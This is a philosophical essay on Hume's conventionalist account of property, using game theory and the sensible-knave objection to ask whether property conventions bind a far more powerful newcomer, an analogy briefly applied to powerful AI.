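# Property as an evolved convention, and whether it binds newcomers who are far stronger

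## Possession, property and convention: the ideas the argument uses

Conventionalism about property is the view that ownership rests on mutual restraint, in which people leave one another's things alone because each of them gains if the others do the same. On this view, neither nature nor a ruler has to assign the things first. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the view in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740). Game theorists and biologists have since worked out how such restraint can begin and persist without a state to enforce it.

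The view raises a question about outsiders. Suppose a few hundred families farm a valley with no police or courts. Each family leaves the others' fields and barns alone, and all of them eat better for it. Then a newcomer arrives that is stronger than all the families combined. It could empty every barn, it has promised nobody anything, and it can farm for itself. Does it have any reason to respect what the families own? Colonists who landed with guns among people with settled land rights faced a version of that question. People now ask it about AI systems that might become far more powerful than humans.

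### Possession and property

Possessing a thing means having control of it, whether or not anyone accepts a right to it. A thief possesses the bicycle he stole. Property is possession that others recognise as rightful and leave alone even when they could take it. If neighbours stay out of a farmer's barn only because he guards it with a shotgun, he merely possesses it. For the barn to be his property, they must accept that it is his and leave it alone even when he is away.

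Philosophers often use "property" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) treats it as the rules that govern access to resources and control of them. This covers commons open to everyone and resources that a community manages by joint decision. Private property raises the newcomer's question most sharply because it ties particular things to particular people who may be unable to defend them. The entry gives the example of a woman who owns a steel factory. If her workers occupy it, she can call the police instead of fighting them herself. In the valley, people rely on their neighbours' restraint rather than on police. If a newcomer were stronger than any police force, the factory owner would have to rely on the newcomer's restraint too.

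Not everyone would agree that the valley has property. In *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015) reserves the word for rights that a legal authority grants and enforces. Where there is no state, he finds only possession and custom. The distinction matters in modern economies, where a bank lends against a house because a legal title secures the loan, and neighbours' restraint would not give it the same security. But Hodgson also accepts that norms of possession can arise and last where the state is weak or absent, as he says it has been for most of human history, and the families have norms of this kind. A legal definition of property would rule out their case from the start, while a wider one leaves it open. Little is lost here by ignoring the legal distinction, since a newcomer that no state can punish has no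 more reason to fear a law than a custom.

### Conventions and equilibria

A convention is a regular way of behaving that each person follows because the others do, though another way could have served. The stock example is driving on the right, since driving on the left is just as safe where everyone does it. Eating and sleeping are also regular behaviours, but they are not conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) observes. People would eat and sleep whatever their neighbours did. A convention can exist without people ever having met to agree on it. Most philosophers who write about conventions start from David Lewis's 1969 account, which *Convention for One* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view.

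Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes the idea precise. In a simple example, two drivers, Ann and Ben, approach each other on a narrow road. They are the players, and each has two strategies, keep left or keep right. A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a player, here 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

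| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both drivers keep right and Ann alone moves to the left, her payoff drops from 1 to 0. The same is true for Ben, so both keeping right is an equilibrium. Both keeping left is an equilibrium for the same reason. If Ann keeps left while Ben keeps right, either of them gains by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. The game therefore has two equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over the other. Which one the drivers follow has to depend on something outside the table, such as a law, an accident of history or a focal point. A focal point is the solution people expect one another to pick because it stands out.

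If Ann drives among strangers and a share *p* of them keep right, keeping right earns her *p* on average and keeping left earns her 1 − *p*. She therefore does better on the right whenever *p* is more than one half. If 99 drivers in 100 keep right, she earns 0.99 on average by keeping right and 0.01 by keeping left. That gives her an excellent reason to keep right, even if she arrived in the country that morning, promised nothing and had no say in the choice of side.

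Ann's only reason to keep right when the others do is to avoid a collision, which makes the example less encouraging for the valley than it looks. If her vehicle were so massive that no collision could hurt it or slow it down, her payoff would be 1 in every cell, and the other drivers' choices would give her no reason to prefer either side. She would lose nothing by keeping right, but she would switch to the left for a slightly better view, and the others would have to get out of her way.

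Property is a harder case than driving, even between equals, because the parties want incompatible things. Ann is glad when Ben follows the rule of the road, but two people who both want a sack of grain would each like the other to give way every time, no matter whose sack it is. Theorists model such contests with the Hawk–Dove game, in which each side either fights or gives way when attacked. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention explains, this conflict means property doesn't meet Lewis's own definition, which requires each person to prefer that everyone conform. The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf responded with definitions that, in effect, drop that requirement. The definition above also drops it, and requires only that each person follow the rule because the others do.

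### Locke, Hobbes and the conventionalist

The newcomer's position is simpler on two older accounts. John Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), held that labour creates property without any convention. A man owns his person and his work, so when he gathers acorns under an oak he joins something of his own to them, and they become his. He doesn't need anyone's consent, and Locke remarks that he would have starved if he had waited for the consent of all mankind. He must leave "enough, and as good" for others and may take no more than he can use before it spoils. Within those limits his right holds against everybody, so a newcomer that seizes the acorns does wrong however strong it is.

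Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* (1651) that where no common power keeps people in awe, there is no "mine and thine", and a thing belongs to a man only "for so long as he can keep it". In his view, property begins with a commonwealth that can punish people for breaking their agreements, so a newcomer that nobody can punish is outside any such arrangement.

Hume, a conventionalist, agrees with Hobbes that property is a human creation and with Locke that it can exist without political authority, according to Pomona College's lecture notes *Hume on Property* (2024). In *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz (2021) finds Hume ingenious for asking what practical origins lay behind people's attitudes to one another's holdings, rather than seeking a natural relation between a person and a thing, as Locke had.

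Hobbes and the conventionalist disagree about payoffs, as the Pomona College notes explain. Two people each choose whether to take the other's goods or refrain. In Hobbes's ranking, each person most prefers to take while the other refrains, then for both to refrain, then for both to take, and least prefers to refrain while the other takes. Taking is then the better choice whatever the other person does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Hobbes's remedy is a state that threatens takers with punishment. The conventionalist ranks mutual restraint first. Mutual restraint and mutual taking are then both equilibria, and once people reach mutual restraint, they can maintain it without police.

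One doubt in the notes is whether mutual restraint should rank first, since someone who takes his neighbour's goods while the neighbour leaves his alone ends up with both piles, which sounds better than one. The reply on Hume's behalf is that the neighbour will steal in return, so the one-sided outcome never lasts long enough to count. That is a fair reply between people of similar strength. It fails against the newcomer in the valley, because the families have no way to take anything back, and the one-sided outcome can last as long as the newcomer likes. This is why strength matters to the conventionalist, since it can turn a game with a peaceful equilibrium into one that has none.

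### Three ways a convention may bind

Whether the families' convention binds the newcomer also depends on what "bind" means. People use the word in at least three senses, and an argument that the convention binds in one sense may not show that it binds in the others.

A convention binds someone by interest if they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. Hume called interest the "natural obligation" to justice. The classic challenge to it comes from a character in *Leviathan*, the "fool", who asks why anyone should keep agreements when breaking them would make him so powerful that he could ignore everybody else. Hobbes replied that no one can hope to survive without confederates, and that a man who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat them cannot count on anyone to take him in, except by mistake. He added that even a successful rebel teaches others to rebel against him. His reply depends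 on an assumption he had made two chapters earlier, that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Without that assumption, the fool has a case. A powerful newcomer that still needed the families' labour, trade or goodwill would have something to lose by robbing them, but the newcomer in the valley needs none of these.

A convention binds someone morally if they ought to keep it, whether or not doing so benefits them. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms that bind in this way. He argued that a person who conforms does what suits his own preferences and what others want and expect of him, and that, other things being equal, people ought to do what meets both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's objection that rational agents could keep up a convention in Lewis's sense without ever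 regarding it as a norm. Lewis's argument also faces a difficulty in the valley, because the families want the newcomer to conform but conforming doesn't suit its own preferences.

Sugden (2005) instead argues in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if nearly everyone in the community follows it and if each person who follows it gains when those he deals with follow it too. The families' rule meets both conditions among the families, and they will certainly condemn the newcomer if it robs them. But Sugden's conditions predict when people will come to feel that a rule has moral force, and a prediction about the families' feelings does not by itself give an outsider a duty. Someone who believes in the duty will probably have to base it on something more than the convention, such as the harm that robbery does or a Lockean natural right. That further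 support is desirable anyway, because a stable convention of Hume's sort might ratify slavery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on property. If a newcomer were strong enough to free the slaves and did so, it would break that convention, but few people would say it had done wrong.

The last kind of binding is habit. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning gains nothing by it and is probably not thinking about right and wrong. She stops because she has learned to. Hume thought that much respect for property works this way. Parents teach honesty to their children so early that it may take root almost as firmly as the principles most essential to human nature. Habits also save effort. *Convention for One* describes a busy woman who always feeds her cats just before bed, so she doesn't have to remember each day whether she has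 fed them. An ingrained habit can persist when self-interest no longer gives a reason to comply, so habit is the likeliest of the three to restrain someone who could steal safely. But it restrains only those who have acquired it. A newcomer that grew up elsewhere may never have learned to leave barns alone, and one that did learn may be able to unlearn it. Some habits are easier to change than others. The woman could start feeding her cats in the morning tomorrow, whereas a programmer who has always used one language would have to learn another before switching.

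### Why a convention arose and why it lasts

How a convention began may have little to do with what keeps it going. Drivers seldom know why their country drives on the left or the right, and they don't need to, because oncoming traffic gives them enough reason to keep to that side. In Lewis's account, people may first settle on a convention by chance, by agreement or because one option stands out, and they go on conforming because everyone expects it of everyone else.

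Hume thought that people first adopted rules of property out of self-interest alone, and that they could see this interest plainly in a small society but lose sight of it in a nation. According to the Pomona College notes, somebody is stealing something right now and the rules survive, so one person's honesty does nothing to sustain them. The rules then depend more on other supports, including courts, upbringing, and concern for reputation.

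A convention's origin among rough equals doesn't show that it must lapse when someone much stronger turns up, since by then something other than equality may be sustaining it. A long and stable history doesn't show that the convention is safe either, if its stability depended all along on people's power to hurt one another. Both arguments also overlook the possibility that the families may go on respecting one another's fields, each for the old reasons, while the newcomer takes whatever it wants from all of them.

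## Hume's account of property, 1739–1740

The third volume of the *Treatise*, published in November 1740, explains how people like the families in the valley could come to leave one another's barns alone. Hume begins with human weakness. A lion needs a lot of food but is strong enough to get it, and an ox is weak but lives on grass. A human being needs food, clothes and shelter and has very little to get them with. People make up for this by living together, which lets them combine their strength, specialise and help one another through bad luck. They don't have to work out these benefits in advance, because sexual attraction brings couples together, affection for their children keeps them together, and the children learn the benefits of company by growing up in it.

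Larger groups run into trouble, partly because of human nature and partly because of the nature of goods. Hume thinks few people love any other person more than themselves, but that in almost everyone the kind feelings, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. Most men with families, for example, spend the largest part of their fortunes on their wives and children. But because this generosity is narrow, it can lead a man to steal from his neighbours for his children, which is as dangerous to them as stealing for himself.

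This would matter less if goods were harder to steal. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind. An attacker can injure someone's body but gets no use out of what he destroys. But possessions, such as a sack of grain, can pass to a thief undamaged, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone.

Property has a point only where generosity is limited and goods are scarce. Close friends share what they have, and nobody bothers to own air where there is plenty for all. The Pomona College notes add that extreme scarcity also rules property out. If two people are dying of thirst and there is one canteen, neither gains from a rule against taking it. A newcomer that could make all the goods it wanted would face no scarcity of them, so it would have no use for the families' rules. It would also have little motive to raid their barns, though it might still want something it couldn't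 make, such as their land.

### A sense of common interest

Hume argues that kindness to strangers is too weak to restrain the desire for gain, so the desire has to restrain itself. Each person notices that he will end up with more if he leaves his neighbour's goods alone, "provided he will act in the same manner with regard to me". The condition matters because a farmer who left other people's grain alone while they took his would go hungry. According to Queloz, each person therefore has to grasp that he has reason to refrain if the others do, that they have the same reason, and that they all recognise this. If a farmer thinks his neighbour expects to be robbed, he will expect the neighbour to strike first, and neither will benefit from their common interest.

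Hume calls the result a convention and compares it to two men rowing a boat. Each pulls his oar because the other does, though they have never promised each other anything. In his view, a promise couldn't have started the practice because promising is itself a convention. People learn restraint gradually from the trouble that follows when someone breaks the rule, and the experience makes them more confident about how others will behave. He thinks languages and the use of gold and silver as money developed in the same way. Sugden (2019) points out in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that Hume doesn't explain how this process works, and suggests that it might begin with tacit agreements in small groups and spread outwards.

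Hume calls the state of nature, the supposed condition of people before society, a philosophical fiction, so his story isn't meant as history. His reason is that any parent who wants peace among the children has to make some rule about whose things are whose. Queloz reads the story as a model of the need that property meets. On that reading, it would count against Hume if people often fought over scarce goods and still failed to develop any rule to prevent the fighting, even though nothing obvious stood in the way. Finding a society without the European idea of property wouldn't refute him.

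For Hume, words such as "property" and "right" mean nothing until people follow the rule, so it's a mistake to explain the rule by saying that it protects property. He denies that this made it permissible to violate property in the state of nature, because there was no property to violate. This leaves open whether property exists between the families, who have such a rule, and an arrival that has never followed it.

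### Who gets what

A rule against taking other people's possessions is useless until people know what belongs to whom. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume rejects giving each thing to whoever can make the best use of it, though this sounds like the most sensible answer. Several people may be able to use the same thing equally well, and everyone judges such questions in their own favour, so the rule would bring back the quarrels it was supposed to end.

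People founding a society would instead let everyone keep what he already has. Hume thinks they would accept this easily, because people grow fond of things they have long used and can live without things they have never had. But the rule is suitable only for the founding, because if it stayed in force, a thief would own whatever he had stolen.

After society is founded, four other rules assign property. Occupation gives a thing to the first person to possess it. Prescription gives it to someone who has held it for a very long time, once the original title has become obscure. Accession gives the owner of a thing any lesser things closely connected with it, such as the fruit of a garden or the young of a herd. Succession gives children their parents' property. Because these rules depend heavily on luck, goods often end up with people who have little use for them. Hume therefore argues, in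 *Of the transference of property by consent*, that owners should be able to give or exchange things by agreement, which moves goods to people who want them without giving anyone an excuse to seize them.

Usefulness explains why people need some rules of this sort better than why they have these particular ones. In a footnote, Hume suspects that the choice comes mostly from the imagination, or "the more frivolous properties of our thought". When two things already go together in the mind, people like to add a further connection, much as they like to shelve similar books side by side. A man and the field he occupies already go together, so it feels natural to make him its owner. Labour has the same effect, because a man who works on a thing alters it, and the alteration connects it with him. Hume gives this account in reply to Locke, who says that the man mixes his labour with the thing, which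 Hume denies is literally true.

Hume illustrates his account with a quarrel between a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard over three bottles of wine: Rhenish, Burgundy and port. He expects an umpire to give each man the wine of his own country, regardless of who is thirstiest. Port is Portuguese, but it is the closest match for the Spaniard. People judge claims to land by the same kind of association. According to Hume, someone who lands on a small deserted island counts as the owner of all of it, but on a deserted island the size of Great Britain he would own only the part he occupied. A large colony landing there would own the whole island at once.

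Sometimes the imagination suggests two owners. Hume retells an old case in which two groups of Greek colonists learned that a nearby city was deserted, and each sent a messenger to claim it. The messengers raced, and the slower one, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear into the city gates before his rival reached them. Philosophers were still arguing over which colony owned the city, and Hume thought the question had no answer. Neither touching the gates nor hitting them with a spear amounts to possession. Each act only connects a man with the city, and the imagination has no precise standard for deciding which connection is closer. The choice of the gates also depended on the imagination, since they are the most conspicuous part of a city and so stand for the whole.

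Hume's appeal to the imagination can explain too much. He holds that the mind passes more easily from small things to great ones than from great to small. By that principle, whoever owned the Orkneys should have found it easy to claim Great Britain, but in fact ownership of the islands follows ownership of the mainland. He replies that people consider the two together and let the larger part decide. Perhaps they do, but a principle that can account for either result doesn't predict much. He also leaves readers free to prefer explanations based on public utility, and gives one himself for inheritance, which he says encourages parents to work hard and save.

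If Hume is right about the imagination, though, even a well-meaning newcomer could be a problem. The families find it obvious that whoever first farmed a field owns it. A newcomer that associated fields with whoever could grow the most grain would find a different rule obvious, and would have to learn the families' rule.

### Which game Hume describes

Vanderschraaf (1998), in *The Informal Game Theory in Hume's Account of Convention*, argues that Hume stated general conditions for solving problems of interaction, as game theory tries to do, and didn't just give examples that happen to fit particular games. Scholars still disagree about which game he had in mind. Hausken (1996), in *Self-interest and sympathy*, uses one game to illustrate Hume's idea of convention and three others to describe political society.

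*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) shows that small changes to the rowing boat example produce different games, so the example doesn't settle the matter. If the men sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if and only if the other does. If each has a pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does. If rowing is tiring and no dinner is waiting, each may prefer to leave the work to the other.

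Property could resemble the boat with one oar each or the boat with no dinner waiting. Suppose Ann and Ben are now neighbouring farmers, and each decides every season whether to take the other's grain. In the first table, a farmer does worse by robbing a peaceful neighbour than by leaving his grain alone, perhaps because robbery ends the help they give each other at harvest.

| Restraint is best if the other refrains | Ben leaves | Ben takes |
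|---|---|---|
| **Ann leaves** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann takes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second table changes only what a lone taker gets, from 2 to 4.

| Cheating alone pays | Ben leaves | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann leaves** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann believes that Ben will leave her grain alone with probability *p*. In the first table, leaving his grain alone earns her 3*p* on average, and taking it earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. She does better by leaving it whenever *p* is more than one half. Restraint can therefore survive a few thefts, but it will collapse if people come to expect theft more often than not. In the second table, which is a prisoner's dilemma, taking his grain earns her 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is 1 more than she gets by leaving it alone, whatever *p* is, so restraint won't last unless something outside the table supports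 it.

Hume's text supports both tables. The rowers and his claim that interest alone was strong enough to maintain the rules when societies were small suggest the first. But Hume also allows that a man may impoverish himself by a single honest act and wish that the laws of justice could be suspended for that one act, which suggests the second. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume returns to the rowers and describes things that benefit everyone if all do their part but lose "all advantage if only one perform". That fits either table, since someone who refrains alone gets 0 in both. The tables differ in how well the other person does by taking, which Hume doesn't specify.

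In *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, Barry (2010) argues against Russell Hardin, who thought that Hume explained social order by conventions of coordination. Barry reads Hume's rules of property as a cooperative solution to a prisoner's dilemma, and holds that only a state can provide such a solution once a society grows beyond some small size. He traces this argument to Hobbes.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if the neighbours meet season after season. Assume the payoffs in the second table still apply and each season has a two-thirds chance of being followed by another, which makes three seasons on average. Ann leaves Ben's grain alone until he robs her, then takes his every season. If Ben follows the same policy, each expects 3 × 3 = 9. If he takes from the start, he gets 4 in the first season and 1 in each later one, for an expected total of 6, while Ann expects 2. If both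 take from the start, each expects 3. Restraint is therefore the best reply to Ann's policy, and taking is the best reply to taking, as in the first table. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the chance of another season is above one third. So people who see the rowers' game in property may be right about neighbours who meet for years, even if Barry is right about a single season.

*Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) notes that convention can sustain cooperation in such games only if the players have no commonly known final round. If they had one, both neighbours would take in the final season, because nobody could punish a theft afterwards. Restraint in the season before would then protect nothing, so both would take then too, and so on back to the first season. Cooperation also depends on the victim being able to retaliate, which the families in the valley can't do. If Ann were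 helpless, Ben could take every season and get 4 each time rather than 3.

Sugden, who has developed Hume's theory using game theory, defines convention in a way that makes this limit explicit. A convention in Hume's sense must be an equilibrium that everyone follows and expects the others to follow, and it must also leave everyone better off than they would be with no rule. If a newcomer would do better with no rule, the families' rule fails the second condition when the newcomer is included, so it is a convention among the families but not between them and the newcomer.

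Prokic (2021), in *Hume's "Third Way"*, rejects the equilibrium reading and calls Hume's convention Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. But mutual restraint is Pareto optimal in both tables and unstable in the second, so Pareto optimality can't by itself explain why restraint lasts.

### How sympathy adds approval

Interest explains why people refrain from theft, but Hume also wants to explain why they think theft is wrong. As Queloz reconstructs the argument, an act gets its virtue from its motive, so the first motive for honesty can't have been the thought that honesty is virtuous. People must have had some other reason to act honestly before they could admire one another for it, and interest gave them one.

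The admiration comes from sympathy, by which Hume means people's tendency to share one another's feelings. When a thief takes a stranger's grain, onlookers feel some of the stranger's distress even if they have lost nothing, and this uneasiness becomes moral disapproval. They apply the same standard to themselves, partly because they share others' feelings about them. Queloz quotes Hume's example of a man who is mortified to learn that his breath stinks, though the smell doesn't bother him. Hume adds that politicians strengthen these feelings by praising honesty but couldn't have created them, because words like "honourable" would mean nothing to people who didn't already have such feelings.

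Hume's friend Adam Smith objected that people don't admire a man for the reasons they admire a chest of drawers. This is a good objection to the view that people approve of honesty because they have calculated its usefulness, but a weaker one to the view that they approve of it because they feel for the man who lost his grain.

Moral feeling matters most in large societies, where a single theft does little visible harm to the general order. Hume still claims that theft in such a society is against the thief's long-term interest. This surprises Sugden, because Hume recognises the temptation to free-ride when he discusses draining a meadow elsewhere in the *Treatise*. Two neighbours can agree to do the work, but among a thousand people each will try to leave it to the rest. Hume doesn't expect self-interest and disapproval to be enough in a large society, and wants governments to enforce the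 rules.

A newcomer that sympathized with the families, and so shared their distress, would have a reason not to rob them even if they were too weak to retaliate. Without sympathy, it could understand how the rule benefited the families and still not care.

### The sensible knave

In the conclusion of the 1751 *Enquiry* (Section 9), Hume raises a serious objection to his own theory. He imagines a "sensible knave" who agrees that no society could survive without property and that honesty is generally the best policy. But the knave also sees that an occasional theft could make him much richer without doing noticeable damage to society. He therefore respects property in general but steals in these exceptional cases.

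Hume admits that it would be hard to satisfy a man who thought this reasoning needed an answer. Honest people, he says, hate treachery too much for profit to tempt them. They value their peace of mind and have the satisfaction of seeing knaves caught. A knave plans to cheat moderately and in secret, but he meets a temptation he can't resist, goes too far and loses everyone's trust. Even a knave who is never caught has given up his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost very little.

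The reply most likely to move a knave with no conscience is that he might get caught, and its force depends on the odds. Suppose he gains 10 from a theft if he gets away with it and loses 90 in trust if he doesn't. He gains on average whenever the risk is below one in ten. If he steals only when the risk is one in twenty, he has about a 64 per cent chance of getting caught at least once in twenty attempts. Hume is right that such people tend to get caught eventually. But on these numbers the knave still gains on average, so the danger gives him a reason to choose his thefts carefully, not to stop stealing.

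The appeal to conscience is no better as an argument, since it persuades only people who have a conscience. Queloz thinks Hume never meant it to prove that the knave was irrational. The knave reasons well enough but has a bad character. Queloz acknowledges that others, including Stephen Darwall and David Gauthier, think Hume leaves the problem unsolved. They are right if the problem is to give the knave a reason he would accept.

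*Stability, Convention and the Sensible Knave* (2000), a dissertation on Hume's theory, defends him differently. It argues that Hume never needed self-interest to keep everyone honest all the time, because property can arise if enough people respect it enough of the time. With the payoffs in the first table, slightly more than half would be enough. This is a good answer to the worry that a few knaves would destroy property, but it gives the individual knave no new reason to be honest.

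The knave is also much weaker than the newcomer in the valley. He can profit only while other people stay honest, and he needs their trust, so he has to steal in secret. Barry points out that the knave lives in a society with legal penalties, so he has to fear punishment as well as disorder. The newcomer has none of these worries and could rob the families openly. Hume's remaining replies, about conscience and the simple pleasures, would give the newcomer a reason to stop only if it had a conscience or enjoyed the families' company.

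## Hume's exception for creatures too weak to resist, 1751

In *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that if humans lived among rational creatures too weak to resist them, they would have to treat the creatures gently but wouldn't have to respect their property. The newcomer in the valley could reason the same way about the families.

Hume wants to prove that justice, which for him mainly means respecting property and keeping promises, owes its whole merit to public usefulness. He imagines changing one feature of human life at a time. If a change would make the rules useless and also seems to remove the duty to follow them, he concludes that the duty must have come from their usefulness.

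### Conditions that make property useful

The *Treatise* had already explained property by scarcity and limited generosity, and the *Enquiry* adds better examples. In a fertile country with few inhabitants, nobody bothers to own land. Where land is plentiful but water is scarce, people may own the water and leave the land in common. People also have less use for property when they are generous to each other. Married couples often share everything, and religious enthusiasts have often tried to hold their goods in common, giving up only when selfishness returned.

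Hume also thinks that the rules of property stop applying when scarcity or selfishness is extreme. The survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, whoever owned it. He doubts that anyone would call it a crime if starving people with no government divided the available bread equally by force. A decent man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with somebody else's sword, because his honesty no longer protects him or anyone else. Nations at war suspend justice for the same reason and follow the laws of war instead. Hume thinks a nation must drop even those laws against an enemy that observes no rules.

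Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Most political philosophers accept a list of such conditions, which they call the circumstances of justice and credit to Hume. But Vanderschraaf (2006), in *The circumstances of justice*, argues that the standard conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice.

The condition that matters most in the valley is a degree of equality in power. Annette Baier says in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that Hume added this condition in the *Enquiry* and hadn't mentioned it in the *Treatise*. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015), thinks it was already implicit in the *Treatise*.

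### What the creatures lack

In paragraph 3.18, Hume imagines creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans "feel the effects of their resentment", however badly humans provoked them. He thinks humans would owe them gentle treatment under "the laws of humanity" but, strictly speaking, no justice. He writes that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." They would have possession without property, at least in relation to humans. His wording leaves open whether they could have property rights against one another.

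Hume excludes the creatures only because they lack the power to make anyone suffer for mistreating them. They have reason and feeling. As Baier points out, they can obey orders, give up what they have and resent their position. They could presumably be useful too, since Hume describes a relationship of command and obedience. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes people who can't contribute anything to others from people who can't threaten them, and Hume's creatures are vulnerable in the second way.

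So the families can't rely on their usefulness to protect them. If the newcomer can force them to work, it can take their land and still have their labour. Their usefulness would protect them only if they had something the newcomer wanted and couldn't get by force, such as willing advice.

Hume's creatures are also so weak that they can *never* make their resentment felt, so people who could occasionally burn a crop or kill a guard wouldn't fit the description. He doesn't say how much power a weaker party needs before the stronger one does better by leaving its goods alone.

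Resentment has another role in justice besides making thieves afraid. Vaccari (2026), in *Resentment, injury, and the moralization of justice in Hume*, argues that it helps turn justice into a moral matter and then keeps people's moral feelings stable. In Sugden's similar account of how conventions acquire moral force, people resent being deliberately harmed by an act they had good grounds not to expect, and onlookers who follow the same rule sympathise with them. Onlookers could sympathise with a powerless victim, but creatures whom no rule had ever protected would have no such expectation to disappoint. The families are in that position with the newcomer, though not with one another.

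Hume's argument has a gap. In discussing famine, he weighs everyone's survival against the claims of whoever owns the bread, but he considers only humans when he calls property useless in the creatures' case because "no inconvenience" results from human power over them. A rule protecting the creatures' goods would be extremely useful to them, so his conclusion follows from public usefulness only if they aren't part of the public. Hume excludes them because society "supposes a degree of equality", but whether such inequality should exclude them is the point in dispute. The argument is more convincing as an account of which rules the strong would bother to establish.

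### Animals, American Indians and women

In the next paragraph, 3.19, Hume says that humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals, though he leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. He says that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians, whom he calls barbarous, "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position toward them, and so Europeans threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He adds that in many nations men have reduced women to a similar slavery and denied them all property. Men acting together are strong enough to keep this up, but Hume says that women can usually break the men's confederacy by charm and persuasion and obtain a share of the rights.

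Hume's wording suggests that he disapproved of what Europeans did to the Indians, though his contempt for the Indians makes the passage easy to read as approval. He says Europeans were tempted to imagine that their superiority was of this kind, which presumably means it wasn't. He also accuses them of failing in humanity, which they would have owed even to the powerless creatures, and calls men's rule over women a "severe tyranny". Sugden thinks Hume was uncomfortable with what his argument implied about the Indians, and finds it hard to tell how Hume would have shown that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane.

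Zagorac reports the philosopher Simon Hope's answer, which is that Hume rules out so great an imbalance between human beings by writing of a separate species. On this reading, the Europeans were wrong about the facts. The Indians could resist, so Europeans owed them justice. This condemns the Europeans, but it also makes the Indians' property depend on their ability to fight back. If the Europeans had been strong enough, they would have owed the Indians only kindness.

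Hume describes the conduct of Europeans and of tyrannical husbands without approving of it, but he does endorse the principle that complete powerlessness removes the claims of justice. Barry accepts the description and rejects the principle in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his 1989 book *Theories of Justice*. He thinks Hume's conditions explain very well when moral restraint works in practice, but he denies that they settle what anyone is owed. The conditions account for what victors have done to the defeated, what settlers did to native peoples in North America and Australia, and what humans do to animals.

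Baier believes that relations between men and women led Hume to add the condition. The *Treatise* had a chapter on the special duties of chastity and modesty that society imposes on women. It was natural to wonder afterwards whether women had helped make these conventions, or whether men had made them for their own benefit.

The women in Hume's example differ from his powerless creatures because the men must stay united to dominate them, and some of the men want the women's goodwill. A group of powerful newcomers might also divide if some of them cared about the families or wanted their company, but a single newcomer could not.

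### If the owners are the weak party

According to Zagorac, Barry pointed out in the same book that humans would fit Hume's description of the weaker creatures if they met a species with advanced technology, and took Hume's position to imply that justice would then lapse at once, even among humans. That inference seems mistaken, because the families could keep their rule among themselves. The rule would become useless only if the newcomer took nearly everything and left them as desperate as the people in a besieged city.

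In Hume's example, the strong lose nothing by taking what they like, so self-interest wouldn't give far stronger newcomers a reason to follow the convention.

The newcomer would be morally bound to be kind, but a kind newcomer could still feed the families well, house them comfortably and take their land. Zagorac retells an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge in which travellers in an advanced spaceship find a planet whose rational inhabitants face an ecological disaster. The travellers can move them to another planet where they would live just as well, but the inhabitants, knowing what is coming, refuse to go. The travellers move them anyway, for their own good. Owners can expect their refusal to count even when a well-meaning stranger disagrees, but people who depend on his kindness cannot.

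Zagorac finds other weaknesses in the protection humanity gives the weak. Hume thinks people can feel for anyone, including strangers and animals, but act mainly for those close to them. They have a good deal of choice about whether to act, and kindness doesn't require them to put the interests of the weak before their own. These limits would matter in the valley whenever the newcomer wanted something the families had.

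Sugden gives duties of humanity more weight, at least as Hume presents them in the *Treatise*. There, Hume says that a rich man is morally obliged to share what he doesn't need with people in want, and that a father has a duty to look after his children. Sugden assumes that Hume thought this duty as strict as the duty to repay a debt. The law in Hume's time required British parishes to support the destitute, which they did with local property taxes. On this reading, duties of justice and humanity come from different feelings but are equally strong. Sugden is right that the families might be owed a great deal as a matter of humanity, but neither kind of duty would move a newcomer who lacked the feelings behind it.

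Hume remarks in the *Treatise* that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose", so a newcomer that had learned to respect property among its equals might keep respecting it among the weak out of habit. His example of the Europeans suggests otherwise, since they had grown up with property and, on his account, dropped their restraint when they met people they took to be powerless.

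### How justice spreads

Hume is more hopeful in paragraph 3.21. He describes rules that begin within a family because its members couldn't live together without them. When several families form a society, the rules extend to all of its members but no further, since they would be useless outside it. When separate societies begin to deal with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage", the rules extend to those dealings too. Hume thinks people's regard for justice has grown this way through history as they discovered how useful it is.

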